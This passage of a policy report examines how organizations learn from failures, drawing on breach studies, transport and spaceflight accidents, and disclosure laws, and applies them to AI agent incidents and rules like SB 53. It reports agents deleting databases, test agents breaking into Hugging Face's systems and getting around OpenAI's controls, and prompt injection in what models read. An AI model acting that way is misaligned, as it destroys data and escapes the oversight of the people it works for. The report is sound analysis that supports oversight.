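The studies may disagree partly because they define rivals differently. Jeong, Lee and Lim used Google to identify each company's competitors, while Haislip and colleagues used industry peers, an average of 33 per breach. A close competitor can gain the breached company's unhappy customers. Other companies in the industry gain few of them, but may attract attackers for the same reasons the breached company did.

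Even where peers lost value, the loss was small for each of them. Haislip and colleagues estimate the total loss at roughly $148 million per breach, spread across 33 companies. The average peer was worth $3.35 billion and lost about $4.5 million, which is less than its market value moves on an ordinary day. The fall in share price alone therefore seems unlikely to make a board reorganize its security.

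Haislip and colleagues also found that peers paid significantly higher audit fees in the year of the breach. Auditors may have done more work, or charged more because they took the risk more seriously. Either would fit the evidence that auditors apply what they learn from one client to others. A company is also less likely to overlook a higher audit bill than a tiny change in its share price.

A company whose market value rises after a rival's breach might still use the moment to improve its security and advertise the fact. But Jeong, Lee and Lim found that when a company announced an investment in IT security, its competitors' shares rose as well. Investors apparently thought that the investment made connected companies safer too. If so, the company that pays for better security gets only part of the benefit, and it has an incentive to wait for others to pay.

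### What companies write in their annual reports

Wu counted cybersecurity terms in 70,105 annual reports that 8,727 listed companies filed with the US financial regulator. Companies used more of these terms after their own breaches and after those of competitors, which suggests they notice each other's breaches. Terms related to inflation didn't increase in the same way, so companies weren't just writing more about every kind of risk.

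However, companies that wrote more about cybersecurity were more likely to suffer a breach later, probably because companies at greater risk write more about it, and they may be right to do so. A higher word count is therefore a sign that a company has noticed a danger, not that its security is better. Of the five steps of response, it is weak evidence that the company reached step 3, checking its own systems, and no evidence that it reached step 4.

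Wu then used several language models to judge the tone of the reports, and the results depended on the model. Llama 3 and older methods based on word lists detected a modest change in tone after a competitor's breach, but GPT-4 and finBERT, a model built for financial text, did not. The change could be real but subtle, or it could be noise. GPT-4 and finBERT are also the two models whose tone scores predicted later breaches, which makes the peer effect a little harder to believe.

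How much breached companies disclose about cybersecurity risk seems to depend on how bad the breach was. They wrote more about it than matched companies did only after severe breaches. This fits the UK survey, in which organizations mostly didn't change their spending unless a breach had cost them a lot.

### What carries over to AI agents

Given the breach record, it is reasonable to expect some response from companies that only read about an agent failure, but probably not a large one. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of companies allowing or working toward unreviewed changes by agents fell by 19 percentage points between July and August 2026. Board oversight of risk happened to rise by the same amount at companies that attackers had breached. Plans for agents are easier to change than the structure of a board, but it would still be surprising if reading the news affected companies as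 much as a breach of their own. This is one more reason to suspect that VentureBeat's August respondents differed from those in July.

The likely delay before companies act is harder to judge. Most studies of governance and investment after breaches use annual data, which can't distinguish a company that acted in a week from one that took ten months. Kamiya and colleagues used three-year averages. Some agent safeguards should take much less time to adopt. OpenAI cut off network access on the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, and several US banks were limiting their agents' access within about four months. The breach record is probably a better guide to slower changes, such as redesigning a database or hiring managers who understand agents.

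Large listed companies seem the most likely to respond to a breach. Their boards can set up risk committees, and their auditors have seen what went wrong elsewhere. They also make up most of the companies studied, so there is much less evidence about small ones. Yet some of the best-known agent failures happened to small organizations, such as PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. The founder of a small company may have no outside auditor to recommend giving agents narrower credentials.

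The cost of an incident should also affect how a company responds. If agent incidents follow the pattern in the UK survey, a company will seldom do more than fix the immediate fault after a minor one. That would be a pity, because near misses let companies learn with the least harm. A company may respond more strongly if a customer or a journalist finds the problem first, though the UK evidence for this is fairly weak.

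Rivals could also benefit from an agent failure. After a deletion like Replit's, some customers may switch to a competing product and think they have dealt with the risk. If they give the new agent the same credentials, they have changed supplier without adopting a safeguard. The competitor, having gained customers, may see little reason to change its own defaults.

Unlike data breaches, most agent failures so far had no attacker behind them. Better security at one company can send thieves to another, but restricting an agent that might misread its task doesn't shift the risk to other companies. A company that restricts its agents' access to its own database therefore keeps nearly all of the benefit, which should make it more willing to pay for the restriction.

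That incentive weakens when the agent harms someone else. On this reasoning, companies that use agents should worry more about a case like PocketOS, which lost its own data, than about the Hugging Face break-in. The banks that tightened their controls because of the break-in seem to have worried more about the break-in. They may have been thinking more about what the same behavior could do inside a bank than about what their agents could do to other firms.

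## What do accidents in aviation, rail and spaceflight show about learning from failure?

Studies of data breaches mostly measure spending, board committees or the wording of annual reports, because nobody can count the breaches that better security prevented. Transport accidents are easier to study because airlines and railroads have to report them, regulators can calculate accidents per flight or mile, and some records go back decades. Researchers can therefore measure directly whether an organization had fewer accidents after its own failure or another organization's.

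### How researchers measure learning

The usual tool is the learning curve, which began as a finding about production: the more units a plant had made, the less each new one cost. For accidents, the curve has this form:

ln(accident rate) = a − b × ln(experience to date)

Each doubling of experience, which could be measured in total miles flown, multiplies the accident rate by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.3, the rate falls by about 19%. US airlines roughly fit this pattern. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, according to figures in Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002).

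Such a curve can't separate learning from better engines or stricter regulators. To isolate the effect of failures, many researchers count them separately:

chance of failure = a + b₁ × past successes + b₂ × past failures + other factors

If b₂ is negative, organizations with more past failures are less likely to fail again. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used a model of this kind in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) to study more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, with 426 failures. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, and learned more from failure than from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, a year later organizations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. At that rate, half of what they learned from a failure would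 be gone after six years (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50).

These results may be partly a statistical artifact. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied the same kind of model to random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, whatever had happened before. The model still showed strong "learning from failure". One reason is that the count of successes climbs until a failure occurs, so the rising count seems to predict the failure. The count of failures then goes up by one just as a new run of successes begins, so the extra failure seems to prevent more failures.

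The paper also tested the model on US liver transplants. Under the standard method, hospitals again appeared to learn from deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. A sounder method showed no such learning. If anything, a patient's death within a day of surgery made the same outcome slightly more likely for the center's next patient.

The paper lists Madsen and Desai's launch study among those with this design, along with the airline study and one of the railroad studies discussed below. It doesn't claim to refute them, because their models differ in ways that may reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai's study is probably the most vulnerable to the problem because it counts all past successes and failures.

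### Airlines learned more from varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan asked which kinds of accident teach the most. They studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance. They then calculated how varied each airline's recent causes were:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. Only events from the previous three years counted, and older ones had less weight. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* recommends a limited window as one remedy for the problem with random data, so the model is less exposed to that problem.

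Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across events was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, a large difference given the average of 4.1. But airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied ones (the correlation was 0.82). Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for the number of recent events, but it is hard to fully separate variety from quantity.

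One airline executive described in an interview how seeing different kinds of failures can help an airline learn. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Either case alone might have been blamed on the pilot or the mechanics. When the airline looked at both, it found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone hurry.

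Repeating the same type of error was much less useful to an airline, and reduced its later errors of that type only in accidents with a single cause. This is a reason to doubt that organizations will fix a problem properly just because it keeps happening to them.

Most of the benefit of variety went to specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. The large carriers did not seem to learn from variety in their own accidents, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. They may have had departments that analyzed industry data, or regulators may have pushed them harder. Auditors and boards seem to give large companies a similar advantage after data breaches. A small company that runs one agent may depend much more on its own failures for lessons, and may not survive enough of them to learn much.

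### When others' failures teach

Baum and Dahlin's *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* examined the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. As a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aspired to, the railroad seemed to benefit less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads.

To notice that its accident rate is unusual, a company needs to know both its own rate and the normal one. Few companies know how many incidents per thousand agent tasks would be normal, so an unusual rate is probably a weak prompt for them to look outside the company for lessons.

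Banks learned more from nearby failures. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks and thrifts (savings institutions) had failed or nearly failed. Failures and near-failures in the same geographic market helped them more. A nearby failure also removes a competitor, which could help the remaining banks even if they learned nothing. A near-failure leaves the competitor in business, so any benefit to other banks is better evidence of learning.

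Lessons don't always spread, even between organizations with similar operations. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on Concorde. Air France had not made the changes when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

Outside investigators and regulators can make such lessons harder to ignore. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), another study of freight railroads, compares how much they learned by analyzing their own accidents, copying other railroads' responses, adopting investigators' recommendations and complying with new regulations. Railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, but the lessons reached them through recommendations and regulation. Dahlin and Baum conclude that "failures are too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

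### From crash to rule

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and publishes its evidence, a probable cause and recommendations. But the NTSB can't make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, does that. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of a certain type, or it can write a regulation that covers many types.

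ValuJet Flight 592 shows how long the process can take. In May 1996, it crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had sent oxygen canisters as cargo, with labels that ValuJet's workers took to mean they were empty. The canisters activated early in the flight and started a fire that burned through the control cables, as the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) recounts.

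The NTSB blamed SabreTech, as well as ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractors. It recommended that the FAA monitor contractors' maintenance as closely as the airlines' own. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of cargo hold. In 1998, the FAA ordered airlines to install both by early 2001.

The government also banned such canisters as cargo on passenger planes. The ban resembles a local fix, but it applied to every airline. Fire suppression is a general safeguard because it works no matter what starts the fire.

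The NTSB had asked for the same equipment after a cargo fire on an American Airlines jet in 1988. That plane landed safely, and the FAA, which did not have to follow the NTSB's advice, decided that the equipment would cost too much. The general safeguard was in place about five years after the fatal crash and 13 years after the 1988 fire.

Its recommendations have an 82% implementation rate and require a response within 90 days, according to notes for The Tenth Man Podcast, which cite the Congressional Research Service. Recipients can refuse a recommendation, but the refusal goes on the record.

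Airlines also learn from flights that don't end in accidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations Concept Note 1* (2022) describes programs in the US and Europe that pool safety data from many operators, so that each can compare itself with others. ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* argues that this kind of collaboration, rather than more regulation, took airline safety well beyond what the rules required. But the airlines were already subject to compulsory investigations and rules, so their example doesn't show that voluntary sharing would achieve as much without them.

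Even with this system, people can overlook a recorded danger. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342 collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Starling Insights reports that the FAA had not adopted an earlier proposal to change the helicopter route, which left at most 75 feet of vertical separation between helicopters and planes landing on one runway. The NTSB found 85 occasions in the previous three years or so when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically near the airport, a pattern in existing data that nobody had acted on.

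### Why near misses look like successes

People often treat a near miss as evidence that everything is fine. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager who had made questionable decisions on a spacecraft project. The decisions were always the same, but some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that only luck had saved it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

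In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. Everyone received the same odds of damage, but those who also knew of near misses, in which earlier rovers had come through storms unharmed, were more willing to drive on.

Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, which found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. The researchers argue that near misses "may masquerade as success". Those without a clear warning are more worrying, because an organization may not even classify them as near misses.

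A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it feels. If an activity has gone well n times in a row, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The space shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. That record was compatible with a risk of almost 12% per flight. Engineers had better evidence than the record, because hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, and the original design allowed no such damage. But each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA and its contractor found reasons to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed on a cold morning and all seven astronauts died.

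The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual change the "normalization of deviance". Each decision seemed reasonable given the one before, so nobody had to decide to accept a badly damaged seal. The standard had been loosening for years before the final argument about whether to launch, which people tend to miss when they picture a reckless manager overruling the engineers.

NASA investigated the Challenger accident at length, yet something similar happened with Columbia. In 2002, foam insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, so there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A few months later, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. This time there was a major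 investigation, which produced 29 recommendations, although the foam strike on Atlantis had been just as much of a warning.

### Why lessons fade

Organizations can also forget a lesson after acting on it. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied how drug companies responded to serious errors. After an error, a company paid more attention to safety. As time passed without another, it returned to other goals, such as innovation, and became more likely to make another serious error.

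Organizations can abandon a working safeguard because its success makes it look unnecessary. This differs from ordinary forgetting, in which staff leave or nobody reads the old report. Managers can see what the safeguard costs every month, but not the accidents it prevents. If nothing goes wrong at OpenAI for two years, someone will probably propose cutting its expensive new monitoring, and will be able to say exactly how much computing power that would save.

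### Which conditions do agent failures meet?

| What helps others learn | In US aviation | For AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent public investigation | The NTSB investigates and publishes its findings | Rare; METR and Redwood Research examined one week of events at OpenAI |
| Varied causes | Often several causes in one accident | Yes: software flaws, open network connections, overly broad credentials, out-of-date files |
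| Similar operations | Many airlines fly the same aircraft | Partly: companies use the same models but give them different tools and access |
| A body that turns findings into rules | The FAA | No close equivalent; much of the guidance is voluntary |
| Harm that is hard to ignore | Deaths | Sometimes, but many companies recovered their data |

Variety is the condition for learning that agent failures meet best. Anthropic's review, which eventually traced its incidents partly to its models' own behavior, resembles the airline's comparison of its icing and maintenance accidents. But a company benefits from variety only if it investigates its cases together. Replit, Railway and Amazon each saw mostly their own failure, and nobody was responsible for comparing all three.

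Without investigations of AI agent failures, it is harder for a company to judge which ones happened under conditions like its own. An airline can check whether it flies the same model of aircraft that crashed, but a company reading about an agent failure may not learn what permissions the agent had.

The most worrying cases are those in which deleted databases were recovered. Replit's customer, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all suffered disruption, so these were not pure near misses, but other companies could easily conclude that deleted data can usually be recovered. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made much the same mistake about the spacecraft that avoided failure by luck. The break-in at Hugging Face should be harder to dismiss because the agents reached another company's systems.

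### Are AI companies coming to accept known risks?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he argues that companies increasingly let AI models' output trigger consequential actions, even though the models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has hidden malicious ones in what they read. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison wondered whether anyone would care until there was a headline-grabbing loss. In *Secure By Design roundup*, Shostack (2026) agreed with Rehberger that people are coming to accept defenses for AI that would be shocking elsewhere.

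The best reply to Rehberger is that accepting a known risk is often sensible. A company might let an agent sort invoices, expect it to make mistakes, and keep a backup and a monthly check. That company has chosen the risk and limited the damage rather than drifting into it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a broader version of this argument, though not in answer to Rehberger. It treats AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argues that this doesn't require drastic policy interventions. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also count against Rehberger's view, since companies that had fully accepted the risk would have had little reason to stop.

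But those pauses came after agents had broken into outside systems. Before that, OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message boards but let the June run continue. That decision is much closer to the case of the damaged seals than to that of the invoice agent. The agents were already doing something the test was meant to prevent, and continuing seemed safe because nothing terrible had happened.

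The disagreement therefore depends on when a company sets its limits. A company has accepted a risk if it decides in advance that an agent may do something and what will happen if the agent gets it wrong. But if it notices the agent doing something forbidden and then decides that this was probably fine, its standard has moved in the way Vaughan described.

Rehberger's warning also applies to companies that plan to drop human approval because their agents have done well so far. An agent that has completed 300 tasks without a serious error could still plausibly have a serious error rate of 1%. If it did 10,000 tasks a year at that rate, it would make 100 serious errors, with nobody checking its actions first.

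## Do laws that force disclosure change security practice?

Unlike airlines, which must report their accidents, most organizations whose AI agents failed in 2025 and 2026 could choose whether to report the failure. Several failures became public only because a founder or an employee decided to talk about them. A disclosure mandate is a law or rule that requires an organization to report an incident to the people affected, a regulator or the public. The best-studied mandates for computer failures are US state data breach laws. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018.

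### How a mandate should work, and where it can fail

Someone who learns that a thief has their data can freeze their credit or close an account before anyone misuses it. The company has to pay for notification letters and call centers and may lose customers, which gives it a reason to prevent the next breach. Other companies can see what the breach cost and fix their own systems first. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, trace these hopes for disclosure laws to two slogans, "right to know" and "sunlight as a disinfectant".

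None of this happens unless the company notices the breach and admits it. Research described in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) found that firms that withhold news of cyberattacks from investors tend to have weaker governance and fewer analysts following them, so the companies that most need outside pressure may be the most likely to avoid it. A notice can also be too vague to help. In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni examined 445 notices from 2014 and called for stricter rules on their content to stop firms from playing down the risk.

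Even a clear notice helps only if the recipient acts on it. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring. In another survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored the notification letters.

Disclosure works better when people can use it to choose between businesses. Romanosky and colleagues mention a study of restaurants that had to display hygiene grades, in which inspection scores rose and fewer people got food poisoning. Diners see the grade before they order, whereas a breach letter arrives after the data has been exposed and doesn't show whether a competitor is safer.

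### A 6% fall in identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues counted complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They had figures for all 50 states in 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times (eight in 2005, 19 in 2006 and most of the rest later), so those without a law could serve as a comparison for those that had one. The method is a form of difference-in-differences:

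ln(complaints) = β × (1 if the law is in force, otherwise 0) + state effect + period effect + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona having far more identity theft than North Dakota. The period effect accounts for anything that raised complaints nationwide. β measures how much complaints in a state departed from the national pattern once its law took effect. In the published version, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a fall of 6.1%. Another version gives 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

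The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was getting worse. But states with more identity theft didn't pass them sooner, and the timing depended a lot on chance. A sponsor of California's law credited its passage partly to a spelling error and a page-three news story.

The estimate may be too high. Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a fall in the identity theft that breaches cause, but the complaints they count cover identity theft of every kind. If breaches cause 35% of all identity theft, the highest share they cite, a 6.1% fall in the total means a fall of about 17% in the part that breaches cause (0.061 / 0.35 ≈ 0.17). That seems a large effect for a letter that many people ignore. When they measure complaints per 100,000 people, the fall is only about 4% and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stricter laws also had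 no larger effect than lenient ones.

Comparing states could also hide some of the laws' benefit. Which law applies depends on where the customer lives, so a retailer in Oregon has to notify any Californians whose data it loses. A company with customers across the country therefore had reason to improve its security in 2003, when only California had a law. Any improvement would also have benefited its customers in other states, and the comparison would have missed that.

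Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used a newer method and a longer period. For each state that adopted a law, he built a comparison from a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft had followed a similar path beforehand. The first laws reduced reports by about 5.6%, close to the earlier estimate. He then examined particular provisions:

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
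|---|---|
| Covers encrypted data if the thief also gets the key | −11.5% |
| Company must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must notify people by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Company must report even breaches it considers low-risk | +4.9% |

These effects shouldn't be added together, since states often combine several provisions. But they suggest that who receives the information matters. A regulator can investigate a breach and recover money for its victims, while most consumers can do little beyond watching their accounts. The last row is harder to explain, but people who get many letters about trivial breaches may stop reading them. People might also report more identity theft simply because they have heard about it, though Kesari found little support for that.

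The benefit may not have lasted. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) also found a drop in identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019.

### Did companies become more secure?

Identity theft could fall because consumers protect themselves, even if companies change nothing. Studies of the companies themselves disagree.

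Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in the number of breaches or records lost, whatever the type of breach or law. In *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, Kim, Wang and Wu (2024) found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after disclosure laws took effect. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives who specialize in IT and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

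The laws change how many breaches become public, which makes both results harder to interpret. If a law cut breaches by 20% but raised the share that companies report from half to three quarters, reported breaches would rise by 20%. Vaaler and Greenwood's result is therefore compatible with some improvement in security. The fall that Kim and colleagues found is harder to attribute to changes in reporting, because fuller reporting would have raised their count.

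Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, avoid this problem by measuring the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, instead of counting breaches. The cost of equity fell after states passed the laws, so investors apparently thought the companies had become less risky. It fell less at companies that had already acted to manage cyber risk, as one would expect if the laws made the others catch up. Companies also became more likely to increase their cybersecurity investments and to have a cybersecurity officer.

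The laws probably improved security at many large companies, though not by enough to show up clearly in national breach figures. Some of the changes were general rather than fixes for a particular breach, because security officers are responsible for more than preventing a repeat of the last breach, and the laws also affected companies that had never had one. As in other research on breaches, there is much less evidence about small firms.

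### Customers rarely punish a breach

If disclosure laws changed security practice, it was probably not because customers left breached companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) tracked revenue at 302 stores for 20 weeks around a large retailer's disclosure of a breach. Revenue did not fall overall or when the researchers split the stores by size. This was only one retailer, but customers also stayed with the parent company of TJ Maxx, which lost data from more than 47 million customer records and reported costs of $178 million. A year after it disclosed the breach, its quarterly profit was up 47%, according to figures cited by Romanosky and colleagues.

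Investors also mostly forgive breaches. Tosun found that a first breach had no lasting effect on the market value of large companies. The very largest breaches, which most companies will never have, do seem to reduce the value of a company's brand and other intangible assets by several percent.

The direct costs of a breach may change companies' behavior more than the bad publicity does. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and a company has to pay for notification letters even if every customer stays. Managers may also have overestimated how many customers they would lose. If so, fear of losing customers could become a weaker deterrent as they learn otherwise.

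When an agent deletes a company's own records, the company's reputation may suffer even less, because customers seldom have anything stolen. A disclosure law that relies on embarrassment will probably do little about such cases unless it also gives someone the power to act on the reports.

### The securities regulator's rule

Since December 18, 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company must report the incident on a public form called an 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risk.

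*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (Bell, 2026) found that companies disclose breaches far sooner after discovering them than they did before the SEC's disclosure rule. Their first filings are shorter and less specific, but they follow up more often. Investors react more strongly to these filings than to other breach disclosures, even allowing for the severity of the incident. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) also found that share prices fell after mandatory filings, especially at small companies. It measured raw price changes, so some of the fall could reflect the wider market.

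Companies were unsure what to report. At first, some filed mandatory reports about incidents that were not material, possibly because they feared being second-guessed (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). In May 2024, SEC staff told them to use a voluntary section of the form for such incidents. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed mandatory reports and 50 had filed voluntary ones, according to a count by the law firm Debevoise cited in Compliance Hub (2026). Most incidents that companies first reported voluntarily never turned out to be material.

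Twenty-nine is very few for almost two and a half years, given that thousands of companies are subject to the rule. The materiality test excludes nearly all incidents. Materiality also depends on the size of the company, so the same agent failure could be material to a small software firm but not to Amazon.

The annual descriptions seem to have even less effect on investors. According to Aalto University's summary, a study of 3,440 companies' reports for the first year of the requirement found that companies disclosed more but investors remained indifferent.

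These studies measure what companies disclose and how investors respond, so they can't show whether security improved. The best hint that the rule affects practice is an idea raised in the SEC's 2026 review of its disclosure rules. According to Mondaq, the idea was to simplify the annual descriptions to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". Critics of the rule would have little reason to worry about such pressure if companies treated the descriptions purely as paperwork. Thomson Reuters reported that the SEC planned to propose changes in the fall of 2026.

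### The rules for AI incidents in December 2026

California's SB 53 is the main AI incident law in force in the United States. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit.

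| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What counts | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
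| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Set by each member state |
| Who learns the content | State officials, the governor and legislators | A state office | National authorities and the European Commission |

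California sets a high threshold for mandatory disclosure. The California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is injured or killed. The only incident that counts without actual harm is a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

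California requires little detail in incident reports. Companies must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to explain the cause or what they changed.

Other companies will learn even less. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions that legislators and the governor receive may omit what companies call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From 2027 the state will publish a summary of the incidents, which could show that a type of failure is becoming more common. But a company trying to secure its own agents would need details such as which permissions the agent that failed had.

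The secrecy partly reflects a different aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for future policy while letting developers design their own risk management. The report also warns that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Kesari's results give some support to reporting to officials, since notice to a regulator was among the most effective provisions. But those states also required letters to victims, which SB 53 does not.

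An EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 (A&O Shearman, 2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for systems built into products such as machinery to August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). National authorities still received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

The amendment didn't formally postpone the duty to report in Article 73. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so although the duty has formally applied since August 2026, it probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

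### Would these rules have required the 2026 disclosures?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of SB 53 because the law was in force and covers developers like OpenAI. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI had concluded that existing state laws arguably did not require disclosure, and would have required very little information if they had.

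The result follows from the definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, Anthropic probably didn't have to report the incidents it disclosed in July. The result would probably be the same under New York's law if officials read its definition the same way.

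Article 73 wouldn't have applied either, because an experimental model in a cybersecurity test is not a high-risk system under the Act. Article 55 is more relevant because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but "serious" again mostly refers to harm that has already occurred.

So the most informative disclosures of 2026 were voluntary, and they were also quick. OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after linking its agents to the breach at Hugging Face, and Anthropic made its disclosure a week after starting its review, well within California's 15-day deadline. But OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face had already announced on July 16 that an automated attacker had breached its systems, as KQED reported, and it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI.

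A mandate could have made more difference in October, when Anthropic disclosed its agents' misbehavior on ordinary websites 11 weeks after its review began. If a 15-day reporting rule had covered these incidents, officials might have learned of some of them during the summer.

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made the request in August, though it had opposed the law. A lower threshold would help with incidents like the hack, but the law would still apply only to companies that train the most advanced models.

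That leaves out almost every company that uses agents. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club trained no such models, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required them to report. The breach laws would not have helped much either. Most of them define a breach as someone acquiring or accessing personal data without authorization, and an agent that deletes a customer database may leave nobody with the data. Meta's case in March looks more like a breach, because unauthorized employees could see user data. But Kesari notes that nearly every state has an exception for good-faith mistakes, which might cover it.

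Under the EU Act, companies that deploy AI must report any serious incident they identify to the provider and the authorities, but only if the system is high-risk. Once this rule takes full effect, it could cover a bank's agent that helps decide who gets a loan, but probably not one that tidies up customer records.

### Do mandates discourage companies from looking?

The best evidence that mandates produce more than paperwork comes from the studies in which companies appointed security officers and repaired their controls after the breach laws. These changes cost money, and the companies could have complied by only sending the letters. However, the vague notices that Bisogni examined and the shorter first filings under the SEC rule support the objection that mandates just produce paperwork. Kwon and Johnson also found that hospitals' security investments did less good when a law applied,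 although the law itself was associated with fewer failures.

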